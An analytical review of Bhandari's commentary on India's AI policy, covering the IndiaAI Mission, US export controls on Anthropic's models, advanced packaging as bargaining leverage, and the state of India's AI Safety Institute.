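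Bhandari asks how the IndiaAI Mission has done on three of its objectives (compute, data quality and Indian AI capability) but examines only compute. There is some evidence on the other two. A government backgrounder from the Press Information Bureau reported that the mission's sharing platform had 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026, and that the mission had picked twelve startups from more than 500 proposals. *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reported that the mission released two Indian foundation models in November. Foundation models are general-purpose models on which developers build applications. These counts don't measure quality, but they show that the mission is more than a purchasing scheme.

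India has built digital public infrastructure, shared systems such as its digital identity and payments networks. Some officials want to offer AI resources in the same way, with common rules and low prices for small firms and researchers. Bhandari objects that the hardware would still be imported at world prices and exposed to tariffs, export controls and surges in demand from American cloud companies. He compares this to a subsidised bus service on an expensive toll road. His objection seems right, but he doesn't estimate what Indian-made hardware would cost, and a new manufacturer with small volumes might well need a larger subsidy than the imports do.

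### Whether access will last

*Build, Not Buy* mainly criticizes India's AI strategy for taking lasting access to foreign chips and models for granted. The government calls its approach "AI diffusion", meaning the spread of AI applications across the economy. Bhandari gives two reasons to think that the supply of chips and models for those applications could fail.

Bhandari starts with the Diffusion Rule, which a future American administration might revive. He reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement withdrawing the rule is itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. On that reading, the government must submit the withdrawal to Congress before it takes effect, so the repeal is legally unfinished. The risk has not yet produced a shortage in India, since the country had collected nearly four times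 its target number of GPUs by late 2025.

His other example concerns models. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model so capable in cybersecurity that the company gave only about forty organisations access to it. By Bhandari's count, thirty-nine were American and the other was Britain's AI safety institute (now the AI Security Institute). In June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to a later model, Fable 5.

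Bhandari does not mention that the June order had ended a month before his article appeared. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 became available again first to a set of American organisations.

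*Build, Not Buy* could easily leave readers thinking that the cut-off was still in force, but the way it ended supports Bhandari's argument. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, a power that some European lawmakers called a "kill switch". India had signed Pax Silica four months before the order, and Anthropic's account mentions no exemption for signatories. The cut-off was very close to the arbitrary withdrawal that Bhandari had warned about in March.

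His account of Mythos Preview was also out of date by July. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that a few unnamed Indian organisations had received the model by early June.

He does not distinguish between the two restrictions, which had different causes. Anthropic chose who received Mythos Preview because it feared misuse, while a government issued the June order on national security grounds. A customer that can show it will handle a model safely may persuade a company to relent, but may not persuade a government. He also leaves out models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody can switch off a copy that an Indian user has already downloaded, although the user still needs chips to run it.

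Bhandari also warns that large AI companies could bundle their models with their own apps, or work with telecoms operators to sell AI access together with cloud storage and GPU time, and that Indian developers might then not get fair access. In 2025 he had opposed an outright ban on bundling, preferring to judge each case on its effects. These views are compatible only if the Competition Commission acts in time, which his own figures on years-long appeals make doubtful.

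### Packaging and bargaining power

Bhandari's remedy is to make other countries depend on India for something. He first set this out in April in "India's AI Compute Question", his only chapter in the summit collection. He argued that the government's plans for shared compute deal with access inside India but do little for its place in the global hierarchy. To improve that place, he borrowed the idea of "leveraging bottlenecks" from other Carnegie scholars. He proposed that India find a point in the supply chain that the AI powers need, build industry there and use it in negotiations.

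He wanted India to begin by collecting data. During the US–Iran conflict, India's petroleum ministry had ordered oil and gas companies to report their production, imports, stocks and consumption. Similar reporting on chips, circuit boards, server racks and cooling equipment would show the government where demand was heading. He thought the packaging and testing of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that work alongside GPUs, might be a bottleneck. Data centres were using more CPUs, which are easier to make than the most advanced GPUs. American spending on AI data centres had reached $400 billion in 2025 alone, and he accepted that the boom might not last. He concluded that India should choose its part of the business carefully.

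By July he had moved on to advanced packaging, which places several chips close together, often in stacks, so that data travels less far between memory and processor. AI models move enormous amounts of data in and out of memory, so the shorter distance raises performance without a finer manufacturing process. Bhandari suggests that India make interposers, the layers that connect the chips to each other and to the base beneath, and develop better cooling for the stacks. NITI Aayog had already recommended that India aim for a top-three position in advanced packaging.

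Interposers need a 65-nanometre process, which he thinks India can easily provide. Tata's licence covers that process, but it reportedly plans to open Dholera with older technology, so "easily" is too strong.

He takes his model from the history of ASML. In the 1990s ASML was a distant third behind Nikon and Canon and relied on the German company Zeiss for lenses. It designed new lenses with Zeiss, formed a European research consortium in 1998 to work on EUV light, and later worked with Intel, which did not want to depend on one supplier. Today ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Bhandari concludes that ASML became indispensable by picking a hard problem that the market needed solved and finding partners. He does not consider how many companies made similar bets and failed.

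Packaging other companies' chips would not directly secure India's own compute, because those companies decide where the chips go. If the US government capped sales to India again, Indian buyers might be unable to get even GPUs packaged in India.

Bhandari answers that being indispensable gives a country leverage, and that other countries hesitate to cut off a supplier they need. His description of the Diffusion Rule offers some support for this. Some of the eighteen exempt countries were included partly because they were major semiconductor hubs, alongside close military and intelligence allies.

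Still, ASML has leverage because nobody else makes EUV machines, while a country that ranked third in packaging would have competitors ready to take its orders. Even with its monopoly, ASML faces export controls on its sales to China. Bhandari sees an advantage in the fact that most American export controls don't cover packaging. But Washington would probably have controlled packaging if it saw it as a chokepoint, so the lack of controls that makes the business easy for India to enter also suggests that it would bring little power. India would also find it hard to use a plant that Micron owns as leverage.

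Packaging might therefore strengthen India's case for access to chips, after some years. It is harder to see how it would help with access to models, because by Bhandari's count the only foreign recipient of Mythos Preview was a safety institute.

### Safety institutes

In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari writes that India "has not yet built" safety institutes, frameworks for evaluating and testing models, or security infrastructure good enough for large companies. He says these might have earned India early access to models such as Mythos Preview. Later in the article, he writes that India knows it lacks the infrastructure to evaluate frontier AI safely.

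Bhandari does not explain in any of the three pieces what an Indian institute should test, what powers it should have or how the government should regulate AI. He values safety testing here as a qualification for access, and says little about protecting the public from dangerous models.

India does have an IndiaAI Safety Institute. In December 2024 the government told the upper house of Parliament that it had held a consultation on the institute's scope and operating model (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute on 30 January 2025, according to the government's National e-Governance Division in *Media Interaction on IndiaAI’s safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025). The Atlantic Council (2025), an American think tank, dates the launch to March 2024, but that is when the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, and the parliamentary answer rules out that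 date for the institute.

IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes the institute as a network in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects. By then the mission had chosen eight projects and was inviting more, on subjects such as watermarking, risk assessment and deepfake detection. One of the eight, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, is on "machine unlearning", which means removing the effect of particular training data from a model. A government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described the institute as operating in March 2026.

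Taken literally, Bhandari's sentence is wrong, or at least needs a qualification he does not give. He may have been thinking of something like the British institute, which had tested five AI models by June 2024. The Indian government's descriptions of its own institute cover research and tools but do not mention testing frontier models before release. Others see the same gap, and as late as October 2026 the Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*.

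It is uncertain whether such an institute would have brought early access. Britain is also a close American ally, so its case alone cannot show whether alliance or expertise mattered. The case of CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, supports Bhandari's argument better. In July the agency was looking for software flaws in a dedicated test environment, using substitute models with about 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities, while officials negotiated with Anthropic and Washington, according to an IANS report, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). By October it had Mythos itself for controlled tests in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). Its preparations may have helped it get access, but so may the diplomacy, and Anthropic has not published the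 terms.

Bhandari's colleagues have written about safety institutes at greater length. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) favoured a national institute that would give the government technical expertise and keep India involved in international discussions. They also thought that testing capacity could help counteract burdensome regulation. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024) reported fears in Indian industry of another bureaucracy. He preferred a centre, perhaps at a leading technology university, that would offer labs and cheap compute to people working on problems in farming, water or health. In his chapter on AI safety in the summit collection, Bharadwaj counted fifteen references to AI safety in the 2023 summit declaration from Bletchley Park in Britain, fourteen in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's.

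### Chaudhuri's emphasis on adoption

Chaudhuri, then Carnegie India's director, argued for AI adoption in December 2025. He said India was focused on what AI could do now for farmers, patients and students, while Americans and Chinese talked about superintelligence. His example was a service that gives 16 million farmers AI-driven crop advice in about twenty languages. According to Lokmat Times' *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025), he thought the government did not want to regulate AI while the technology was still developing.

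Bhandari differs in emphasis from Chaudhuri, warning against assuming that India's place in AI is in applications. Their views on export controls are closer. Chaudhuri said that India had been unhappy with its classification under the Diffusion Rule, and that it would need a pragmatic American system as Microsoft, Amazon and Google invested in Indian data centres.

Their difference matters more for some uses than for others. A crop-advice service needs a model that is cheap, reliable and good at Indian languages, but probably doesn't need the newest one. A cybersecurity agency facing attackers with frontier models is less able to wait for access to them. Bhandari's warning about access is therefore more pressing for security, and for Indian companies that want to train large models, than for most of the services Chaudhuri has in mind.

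The IndiaAI Mission still could not pay for much hardware manufacturing without giving up most of its other work, since Tata's fab alone will cost about eight times the mission's whole budget. In his March essay, Bhandari suggested that the second phase of the ISM support Indian hardware firms, which would leave the IndiaAI Mission's funds for models, data and adoption.
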